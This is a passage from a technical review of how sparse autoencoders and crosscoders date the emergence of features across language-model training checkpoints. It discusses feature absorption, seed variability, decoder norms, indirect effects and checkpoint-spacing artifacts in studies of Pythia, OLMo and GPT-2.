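### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had separate latents for its letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting does little harm if the researcher notices it, because the narrower latents together still cover the original feature.

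Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Instead, a second latent specific to "short" was active. Its direction had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that component. Deleting the second latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. After the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction, deleting the latent's contribution no longer had a significant effect.

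This happens because of the sparsity penalty, which grows with total activation. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate latent for each, the total activation on the word "short" is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained a linear probe for each first letter and looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the corresponding latents missed. They counted a token as absorbed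 only if some other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption was more common in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000. It was also more common in sparser dictionaries. It occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature.

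### No natural size

If large dictionaries only split the latents of small ones, a researcher could choose any size and group the pieces afterward. Leask and colleagues tested whether large dictionaries do this, using eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error, which rises if the smaller dictionary already covers what the latent represents and falls if the latent adds something new. Latents tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

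By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of the missing latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. A study using the smallest dictionary could not have dated that feature at any checkpoint.

Larger dictionaries didn't identify the model's features more reliably, because many of their latents combined several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's latents resembled those of a small dictionary, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a complete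 list of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. They studied two models and did not test the very largest SAEs.

More recent theory suggests that better training won't remove these effects. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any optimal solution of the objective must meet, including that no latent can be active only when a particular other latent is also active. A dictionary with one latent for all base64 text and another for its digits would break this rule, so an optimal dictionary can't represent the hierarchy in that way even if the model does. Dorrell also showed that adding latents keeps refining the categories until each direction in the data has its own latent. The analysis ignores the limits of a real SAE's encoder, and reaching one latent per direction would take far more latents than anyone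 would use. But it gives no reason to expect the categories to stop changing at some large but practical dictionary size.

### Random seeds and untrained networks

Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same Llama-3-8B data from different random starting weights and found that only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs.

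Delisle and Tan traced part of the problem to a single direction in the hidden states. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, including four Pythia models, this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance because a few entries were extremely large. A TopK dictionary can rebuild that component with many different combinations of latents, and the combination it learns differs from seed to seed. These latents also ranked among the most important when latents were deleted one at a time. In Pythia-1.4B, only 10% of the 50 most important latents appeared in another run. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward raised this figure to at least 73% in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, though, 32–56% of latents still had no match in another run.

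Some of the remaining disagreement may come from stopping SAE training too early. Bright Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes reached about the same level of agreement between seeds when trained for long enough. This suggests that size affects reproducibility less than shorter experiments imply, though small and large dictionaries may still contain different latents.

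This problem is especially likely in checkpoint studies, because they have to train many dictionaries and usually train each one on little data. If a feature has a latent at step 5,000 but not at step 4,000, the model may have acquired the feature in between, or the two dictionary training runs may have produced different latents.

An SAE can also produce latents with clear meanings from a network that has learned nothing. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the hidden states of Pythia-410M at step 0 and found latents for individual tokens. Such latents are expected because even an untrained model assigns each token its own random vector. As with probes, dating a feature to step 0 isn't evidence that the model learned it. Clear labels also provide little protection against other errors. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,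 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### A toy model of the dates

The calculation for a single feature can be turned into a toy model of dating. Assume that a feature gets a latent once its frequency times its squared strength reaches a cutoff $c$, and that $c$ falls as the dictionary gets larger. If the feature's strength at step $t$ is $t/1000$, its date is

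$$p\left(\frac{t}{1000}\right)^2 = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = 1000\sqrt{c/p}.$$

Features A and B below grow identically, but B is a hundred times rarer. Feature C is as common as A but starts to grow only at step 500.

| Feature | Frequency | Strength at step $t$ | Date, small dictionary ($c$ = 0.0001) | Date, large dictionary ($c$ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | $t/1000$ | 100 | 10 |
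| B | 0.0001 | $t/1000$ | 1,000 | 100 |
| C | 0.01 | $(t-500)/1000$, from step 500 | 600 | 510 |

With either dictionary, A gets a much earlier date than B, although the model develops both at the same rate and they differ only in frequency. The larger dictionary moves both dates earlier and shrinks the gap from 900 steps to 90, but A's date is still a tenth of B's. Repeating a study with a larger dictionary would therefore not reveal the error. Dictionary size changes the order of B and C. C gets the earlier date with the small dictionary, even though B had been growing for 500 steps before C appeared, and B gets the earlier date with the large one.

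The relevant frequency is how often a feature appears in the text used to train the dictionary, which the researcher can choose. If that text contained B as often as A, the two would get the same date from the same checkpoints. Balancing the text this way would be a useful test because frequency also affects the model. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors for common words settle sooner, so common features may really develop earlier. An ordinary SAE study can't separate that effect from the dictionary's bias toward common features.

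Frequency can't easily explain why token-level features come first, because a category is at least as common as any of its members. Plural nouns are more frequent than the token "dogs", so the cutoff should favor a latent for plurals over one for "dogs".

Absorption could make token features appear to emerge before category features. Suppose a dictionary already has a latent of strength 1 for each plural noun, which is plausible because token latents exist from step 0. The model then begins to add a plural direction of length 0.2 to all of these nouns, at right angles to their existing latents. A separate plural latent would raise the total activation on "dogs" from 1 to about 1.2. Tilting the "dogs" latent toward the plural direction would raise it only to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$ and rebuild the hidden state equally well. The penalty on total activation therefore favors tilting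 the existing latents, and the plural feature gets no separate latent. A larger dictionary can hold latents for more of the rarer nouns, which would leave fewer nouns for a plural latent to represent. Increasing the dictionary size could then make token latents appear earlier and category latents appear later or not at all. No published study seems to have tested this on real checkpoints.

### One dictionary after another

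Xu and colleagues trained a series of SAEs with a method they call SAE-Track. They trained the first on step 0 of Pythia-410M with 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started from the previous SAE's weights and trained on the next selected checkpoint with 5 or 15 million tokens. They matched latents by number, so latent 500 at one checkpoint counts as the continuation of latent 500 at the previous one.

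Xu and colleagues divided latents into token-level ones, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", and concept-level ones, which respond to several related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. Token-level latents were present from the start, while concept-level latents began to form later, a phase they illustrate with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000.

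Matching latents by number keeps each one's history continuous, but what a latent responds to can change during training. One latent responded to the token "firm" at step 0, both in "hold firm" and in "oil firm". By the end of training, it responded only to the company sense, so its first appearance can't date that sense. Other latents moved to a different token or to a broader concept, which Xu and colleagues call "shifting". They acknowledge that consistently tracking all the initial latents isn't feasible.

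They also measured progress without relying on the latents' changing meanings. For each latent in the final dictionary, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most, and compared the model's hidden states for those same tokens at every checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}\,(\text{the 25 examples}) - \overline{\cos}\,(\text{random examples}).$$

Here $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. The measure was high from the start for token-level latents and rose gradually for concept-level ones.

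Much of the difference at the start of training follows from the definitions. The 25 examples of a token-level latent are mostly the same token, and an untrained network gives repeated tokens similar hidden states. The examples of a concept-level latent contain different tokens, which start with unrelated random vectors. Xu and colleagues note an intermediate case where a latent might respond to 15 words ending in "-ed" and 10 ending in "-ing". If these are two forms of one verb, such as "utilized" and "utilizing", half of the 300 pairs repeat the same form, so the measure would already be about halfway up before training.

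The later rise for concept-level latents is better evidence. The examples stay fixed and the comparison uses the model's own hidden states, so the rise means the model came to represent related words more similarly. Once the examples are chosen, a feature's rarity no longer delays its curve. But the final dictionary still determines which features the study can follow, and a larger one might have split some concepts into separate tokens.

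Xu and colleagues tested whether training the dictionaries in sequence had created the pattern. They started again from the final checkpoint and worked backward, and the overall progression was similar. It was also similar in other layers, two other sizes of Pythia and two GPT-2 models, apart from a disruption early in the smaller GPT-2's training. But they don't report repeating the analysis with another dictionary size. They also don't state the size they used, but one latent is numbered 20,242, so the dictionary had at least about 20,000 latents.

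### One final dictionary for every checkpoint

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one SAE on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it unchanged to 25 checkpoints. Latents then don't need to be matched across checkpoints, but like a frozen probe, a latent responds only once the feature lies roughly along its final direction. Xu and colleagues found that most latent directions drifted substantially during training, even after their meanings had settled, so a fixed dictionary could date many features too late.

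The dictionary was unusually small, with 512 latents for hidden states of 5,120 entries, and only one latent could be active at a time. Sawmya and colleagues applied it to the hidden state at the last token of each of about 26,000 exam questions, which came from the MMLU and MMLU-Pro benchmarks and covered many academic subjects. They had a language model name the latents and kept those whose names best predicted when the latents were active. They then assigned latents to nine subjects by how similar each latent's name was to the subject's name.

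Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end. In between, the share fell by 31.8 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Five subjects had some activity from the first steps, while the other four had none until around step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the early subjects benefited from the amount of numerical, symbolic and formal language in the training text.

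Their list of latents suggests a simpler explanation:

| Subject | Reported onset | Latents assigned | Includes "Logical and Mathematical Concepts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Early | 29 | Yes |
| Economics | Early | 25 | Yes |
| Physics | Early | 17 | Yes |
| Mathematics | Early | 14 | Yes |
| Law | Early | 12 | Yes |
| Biology | Late | 7 | No |
| Business | Late | 6 | No |
| Chemistry | Late | 5 | No |
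| History | Late | 3 | No |

Every subject dated early has more latents than every subject dated late. A subject counts as active if any of its latents is active, so a subject with more latents has more chances to be dated early. If the number of latents were unrelated to onset, the probability of a complete split like this would be 1 in 126.

The latents also overlap between subjects. Only the latent named "Logical and Mathematical Concepts" belongs to all five early subjects and none of the late ones. If it was active at the first checkpoints, it could produce the division between early and late subjects by itself. Only 211 of the 512 latents were ever active during SAE training, so 3% of the concepts is at most six latents. Sawmya and colleagues don't report which latents were active early, so their results neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out.

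Dictionary size affects the dating because it changes how many latents each subject gets and what they are named. Sawmya and colleagues compared six sizes from 32 to 1,024, but only on how well the latents' names predicted their activity. They chose 512 because it scored best, and dated the subjects only at that size. The most useful check would be to repeat the dating at the other sizes, with the same number of latents for every subject and no latent shared between subjects.

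*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) uses crosscoders to fit one dictionary jointly to all the checkpoints. This avoids both matching features by number and relying on the final checkpoint alone, but the researcher still has to choose the dictionary's size.

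## How crosscoders assign a feature to a stage of training

A crosscoder gives each latent a single set of activations for the whole training run, so the researcher doesn't have to match latents between dictionaries. For a token $x$, the researcher collects the hidden state $h_c(x)$ at every chosen checkpoint $c$. An encoder combines these hidden states into one list of activations, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's hidden state from the list:

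$$a(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E^{(c)} h_c(x) + e\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_c(x) = b^{(c)} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i^{(c)}.$$

Here $E^{(c)}$ is the encoder's weight matrix for checkpoint $c$, $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and $e$ and $b^{(c)}$ are learned offsets. In this basic design, latent $i$ has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint, but its direction $d_i^{(c)}$ can turn, lengthen or shrink. Training minimizes

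$$\sum_c \big\|h_c(x) - \hat{h}_c(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(a_i(x)\,\|d_i^{(c)}\|\big),$$

where $\Omega$ is a rising function that penalizes active latents.

In the standard SAE described earlier, every direction has length 1. In a crosscoder, a latent's direction can have a different length at each checkpoint, and these lengths indicate when the feature is present. Suppose a latent is active on plural nouns, but the model has no plural direction yet at step 64. Anything the latent added to the reconstruction at step 64 would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks its direction at that checkpoint to almost zero. Researchers therefore treat the length $\|d_i^{(c)}\|$, called the decoder norm, as the feature's strength at checkpoint $c$. The penalty includes the norm because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its activations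 and lengthening its directions to compensate.

With two checkpoints, the usual summary is the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{(2)}\|}{\|d_i^{(1)}\| + \|d_i^{(2)}\|}.$$

A value near 0 assigns the latent to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 assigns it to the later one, and a value near 0.5 means the two share it.

A latent's decoder norms can be compared across checkpoints, but not with those of other latents. He et al., who fitted a crosscoder to Pythia's readout, point out that halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder norms at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The height of a latent's norm curve over training is therefore arbitrary, and only its shape is meaningful.

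### Latents that form near step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 saved checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, and 12 spread over the rest of training. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had between 6,144 and 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B.

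Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, began to form around step 1,000 and reached their peak norms at various later times. Most latents' directions also turned sharply near step 1,000, ending almost at right angles to their earlier directions. The mix depends on the layer. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents already existed at step 0.

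The rise of emergent latents from around step 1,000 is the best-replicated result in the study. It reappeared in two Pythia-160M runs with other random seeds, in a crosscoder trained on a different text collection, and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. It also appeared in a refit on every other checkpoint. The exact timing of the rise is uncertain because Pythia has no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

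The GPT-2 run did differ in that its initial latents peaked some time after step 0. Ge and colleagues attribute this to preprocessing, which scales every checkpoint's hidden states to the same average size. GPT-2's position vectors are so large at first that scaling the states down makes the token latents look weak.

The evidence for an order *among* the emergent latents is weaker. Ge and colleagues sampled 100 of them from Pythia-160M and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of each from the ten passages that activated it most. The scale ran from 1, for a single word, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. More complex latents tended to reach their peak norm later ($r$ = 0.309, $p$ = 0.002), but complexity accounted for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. With 100 latents, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.48. The peak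 can also come long after the feature emerges, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and keeps growing until step 100,000 counts as late.

In Pythia-6.9B, they also used simple rules to find three kinds of latent and compared when these appeared:

| Kind of latent | When it is active | Steps at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | After one particular token, whatever the current token is | About 1,000–5,000 |
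| Induction | On the second A in a sequence such as "A B … A B", which helps to predict B | Mostly 10,000–100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | On a large number of tokens, but only in specific contexts | Mostly 10,000–100,000 |

Ge and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy from previous-token to induction to context-sensitive latents. The reported ranges separate previous-token latents from the other two, but not induction from context-sensitive latents. There is also an independent reason to expect previous-token latents before induction latents, which is that the attention heads that continue repeated sequences depend on other heads that pass along the previous token. The order doesn't test whether syntax comes before semantics, because none of the three kinds of latent corresponds to a syntactic or semantic category.

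A test on subject–verb agreement comes closer. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent in Pythia-160M contributed to the choice of verb. Latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Deleting a few dozen of the top latents disrupted the model's performance, which is evidence that the model uses the information they carry. But Ge and colleagues ranked the latents by their average effect over all 32 checkpoints, which favors latents that last a long time over those that matter briefly.

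### Checking decoder norms against probes

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the decoder norm tracks information in the hidden states. For latents in a 6,144-latent crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict whether the latent was active, using only that checkpoint's hidden states. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents, so a latent's activity usually became easier to predict as its norm rose.

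The crosscoder computes the probe's labels from all 32 checkpoints together, so the check can't show that a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. It could also miss an earlier form of the feature. For example, the model might have a plural direction that covers only common nouns at step 2,000 and nearly all nouns by step 10,000. If the latent's shared activations follow the broader pattern, a probe at step 2,000 will predict them poorly and the norm there will be low. Both would then give a date that is too late for the narrower feature.

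Like any probe result, this one concerns decoding and does not show whether the model uses the feature. It also comes from the smallest dictionary, while the results on emergence come from dictionaries with 32,768 and 98,304 latents.

### Relative indirect effects

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut based their dates on use instead of decoder norms. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, they fitted crosscoders with $2^{14}$ (16,384) latents to the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each crosscoder covered only two or three checkpoints. They then measured how much each latent helped the model choose the right verb in agreement tests. Their score for a prompt is

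$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{correct verb}),$$

and a latent's indirect effect (IE) is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means the latent was helping. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint $k$ is that checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,k} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,k}|}{\sum_c |\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}.$$

To avoid thousands of separate deletions, they estimated the effects from gradients. They also set effects below 0.1 to zero, which can exaggerate differences near that cutoff. A latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.11 at two checkpoints would have a relative effect of 1 at the second, because the 0.09 would be set to zero.

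For Pythia-1B, the main comparison used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These match steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if a step is rounded to 2 million tokens. The researchers took the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint and described what activated them, without seeing the relative effects. Some of the results were:

| Latent responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
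|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for word pieces and particular words give way to detectors for grammatical categories. They report a similar shift in OLMo. In BLOOM, many early latents responded to a single language, and more of the later ones responded to several.

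They also checked the effects by deleting each task's ten most important latents one at a time. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the measured damage, which is partly expected because it estimates the same quantity. The correlation for the relative decoder norm averaged 0.787, and was only 0.316 for one agreement task on the two earliest checkpoints. A latent's norm can therefore be a poor guide to when the model uses it, especially early in training.

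Indirect effects depend on the model's outputs, so their timing also reflects any delay in the readout. He and colleagues found that a probe could recover the subject's number from Pythia-1B's last hidden states early in training, before the model's own readout expressed it. A general number feature may therefore have been decodable already while the latents with the largest effects were still mostly detectors for words and word pieces. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and prompts, but it suggests that the shift Bayazit and colleagues reported shows when grammatical latents begin to affect the output, which may be later than when the model first encodes grammar.

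### Checkpoints chosen at jumps

Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in accuracy on subject–verb agreement and in the similarity between the middle-layer hidden states of different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. They then used agreement tests from the same benchmark to decide which latents mattered.

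This choice helps find checkpoints that differ, but it also makes development look like a series of stages. Suppose grammatical latents replaced word-piece latents at a steady rate between steps 512 and 2,000. The checkpoints at either end of that period would still contain different latents, just as they would if the change had happened all at once. With three checkpoints, each latent can also be given only one of three dates. A latent that forms at step 600 and one that forms at step 1,900 both first appear at step 2,000. Any latent that forms during the remaining 98.6% of training is dated to step 143,000.

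Selecting checkpoints at jumps doesn't explain why word pieces came before grammar, because nothing in the procedure favors word-piece latents at the earlier checkpoint. The direction of the shift is therefore better supported than its timing. But some latents don't fit this order. The Pythia latent for prepositions mattered almost only at the end, although prepositions are a small, common class of words and Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT learned to predict them early. In OLMo, a latent for nouns formed from verbs had an effect only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, the opposite of the Pythia result. Three of the seven OLMo latents assigned to the final checkpoint detected newlines.

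Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions. Repeating the analysis with evenly or randomly spaced checkpoints would show whether the latents still fall into distinct groups.

### How the sparsity penalty can hide a shared feature

A feature can be present at two checkpoints and still look specific to one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a crosscoder comparison of a base model with its chat-tuned version, and traces it to the L1 penalty, the version of the objective with $\Omega(u) = u$.

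A simplified calculation shows how it happens. Take a latent with activation 1 for a feature at right angles to all others. If the feature has strength $s_c$ at checkpoint $c$, a decoder norm of $n_c$ costs

$$(s_c - n_c)^2 + \lambda n_c, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad n_c = \max\!\big(0,\; s_c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from the norm at every checkpoint, so a weak early form of a feature can disappear. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature with strength 0.9 early in training and 4 later gets norms of 0 and 3. Its relative decoder norm is 1, the value for a feature that exists only at the later checkpoint, while the true strengths would give 0.82. The relative indirect effect would not reveal this error, because deleting a latent whose direction has length zero changes nothing.

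The L1 penalty also does not favor keeping a shared feature in one latent. One latent that covers both checkpoints adds a penalty of $a(\|d^{(1)}\| + \|d^{(2)}\|)$. Two latents that cover one checkpoint each, with the same activations and directions, add the same total penalty and reconstruct the hidden states equally well. If the dictionary has room for both, one continuous feature can look like an early feature that disappears and a late one that replaces it.

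Minder and colleagues test for these errors with latent scaling, which measures how strongly a latent's direction in one model is present in the other. To reduce the errors, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens. Two separate latents take up two of the limited places and a shared latent takes up only one, so training favors shared latents. They report that this change greatly reduces the number of latents that wrongly appear to belong to only one model.

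Bayazit and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, so both errors could affect their results, and they don't report a test like latent scaling. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions. With their settings, the same calculation gives a cutoff strength of about 0.15 for a rarely active latent. The average hidden state in Pythia-160M has a length of about 28 after their scaling, so few features should vanish this way. But their penalty is also a sum over checkpoints, so dividing one feature between latents from different periods doesn't increase it.

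Ge and colleagues found such divisions, which resemble feature splitting in ordinary SAEs but happen across time. In the 98,304-latent crosscoder for Pythia-160M, three latents responded to long passages with repeated text. Each existed for a different part of training, appearing and vanishing abruptly. When the researchers searched dictionaries of several sizes for similar directions, they found exactly one such latent at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total over the whole run increased with dictionary size. A larger dictionary would therefore produce more emergence dates for what may be one continuous feature, and all but the earliest would be too late.

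They describe this splitting as rare and say it mostly affects latents that are active on many tokens. Context-sensitive latents are active on many tokens by definition, since they must have more than 4,000 activations in the 20 passages where they are strongest. The complexity rating has a similar bias, because the instructions for a score of 4 mention dense activation. Some of the late dates for context-sensitive and complex latents could therefore belong to new versions of older features.

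The induction dates may have the same problem. The repeated-text latents contribute to the model's performance on induction, and at least one exists at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, but most induction latents in Pythia-6.9B appeared at step 10,000 or later. The two results come from different models and use different definitions, so they don't directly conflict. Grouping latents with similar directions before dating them, as Ge and colleagues did for the repeated-text latents, would show how much of the order remains.

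### The checkpoints included in the fit

The date a crosscoder assigns to a feature also depends on which other checkpoints are in the fit. He and colleagues tested this with their readout dictionaries. They called a latent early-decaying if its norm was high early in training and much lower later. In their main Pythia-1B dictionary, fitted to 32 checkpoints from step 0 onward, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying. When they fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%.

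When He and colleagues cut the original dictionary's curves to start at step 256 and classified them again, 25.4% still counted as early-decaying. The dictionary fitted without the earlier checkpoints has almost no early-decaying latents, and its inability to contain latents that peak before step 256 doesn't fully explain the difference. The model's weights from step 256 onward are the same in both cases, so the classification depends on which earlier checkpoints the fit included.

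One likely reason is that the objective gives every checkpoint equal weight. In the earlier calculation for a single SAE, adding a latent for a feature with frequency $p$ and strength $s$ lowered the loss by about $p\,s^2$. In a crosscoder, the savings add up over the checkpoints:

$$\text{saving} \approx p \sum_c s_c^2.$$

In the main dictionary, nine of the 32 checkpoints fall at or before step 128, in the first 0.1% of training. The readout changes little over most of that period, so a latent that fits the readout's initial random arrangement is useful at all nine checkpoints. Without those checkpoints, separate latents for that arrangement are much less useful.

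Ge and colleagues' 32 checkpoints have the same distribution, so the same reasoning applies to later features. A feature present from step 1,000 onward contributes at 21 checkpoints, and one present from step 14,000 at 12. If the two are equally common, the later feature has to be about 1.3 times as strong for its latent to save as much. Keeping every other checkpoint, as in their robustness test, barely changes these proportions.

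Missing early checkpoints also complicate comparisons between model families. He and colleagues found that most latents in OLMo-2-7B's readout emerged late and that few decayed early, unlike in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. But the earliest OLMo checkpoint in their fit is from step 150. They conclude that the lack of earlier checkpoints could explain why so few latents decayed early, so the difference need not come from how the models learn.

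In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the fits to pairs of checkpoints sometimes give different dates from the three-checkpoint fit. The descriptions below are for latents with large effects in Pythia-1B:

| Latent responds to | Checkpoints in the fit (steps) | Where its effect is largest | Share of its total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns for groups of people | 512 and 2,000 | 512 | 1.00 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 512, 2,000 and 143,000 | 2,000 | 0.68 |
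| Plural nouns for scientific concepts | 2,000 and 143,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Plural nouns in technical text | 512, 2,000 and 143,000 | 143,000 | 1.00 |

In the three-checkpoint fit, the latent for plural nouns for people has almost no effect at step 512 (0.02), but a latent with a similar description in the pairwise fit matters only at that step. The two are separate latents with descriptions written by hand, and the model may have several plural features for people or for technical terms. Bayazit and colleagues are right that the pairwise fits show the same general trend from words and word pieces toward categories. But a date for "plural nouns for people" based on one latent from one fit isn't reliable.

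Even with the checkpoints fixed, the profiles vary with the dictionary's width and sparsity. He and colleagues compared 21 dictionaries for Pythia's readout, including these:

| Model | Latents | Sparsity weight | Early-decaying (%) | Persistent (%) | Late-emerging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | 46 | 1 | 53 |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.0 | 28 | 43 | 28 |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7 | 83 | 10 |
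| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41 | 22 | 37 |
| Pythia-1B | 16,384 | 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 21 |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24 | 64 | 11 |

Either 1% or 83% of the latents in Pythia-160M's readout persisted throughout training, depending on the sparsity weight. Across the settings, the median latent peaked anywhere from step 0 to step 8,000. Repeating a fit with another random seed changed the shares by about one percentage point, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that a profile is independent of the settings. The period of fastest overall change, described earlier, was much more stable.

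These dictionaries describe the readout, and nobody seems to have run the late-start test on hidden states. Ge and colleagues varied the dictionary size, but they don't report whether the complexity correlation or the order of the three kinds of latents changes with it.

### Lifetimes counted in checkpoints

Ge and colleagues also asked how long features last. They defined a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3:

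$$\text{lifetime}_i = \big|\{\,c : \|d_i^{(c)}\| > 0.3\,\}\big|.$$

Most emergent latents passed this cutoff at more than 60% of the checkpoints, which they take as evidence that models retain the features they learn. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, so the count mostly reflects the first 7% of training:

| Period in which the latent is present | Checkpoints | Share of the 32 checkpoints | Share of training |
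|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 3,000 to the end | 19 | 59% | 98% |
| Step 14,000 to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| Step 47,000 to the end | 8 | 25% | 67% |

A latent that lasts from step 14,000 to the end covers 90% of training but has a much shorter measured lifetime than one that disappears after step 9,000. To pass 60%, a latent must be present at 20 or more checkpoints, and one that first appears after step 2,000 cannot reach that number. The result therefore shows mainly that most emergent latents had formed by step 2,000. Early features would look more durable than late ones by this measure even if no feature ever disappeared.

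Counting steps instead of checkpoints would fix this. Each checkpoint would be weighted by the number of steps until the next one, and the lifetime of a latent that forms late would be divided by the number of steps left when it forms. The 0.3 cutoff also needs a common scale, because doubling a latent's norms and halving its activations could move it above the cutoff without changing the fit. Dividing each latent's norms by their maximum, as Ge and colleagues did for their plots, would provide one.

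## How checkpoint spacing and the time axis shape dates and abruptness

The measured lifetimes of crosscoder latents depended on how many checkpoints fell in each part of training. With any instrument, the measured date and abruptness of a change also depend on checkpoint spacing, because researchers can't examine the model between saved checkpoints. The same curve can also look gradual when plotted against training steps and sudden on a logarithmic scale, or the other way round.

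### Dates as intervals

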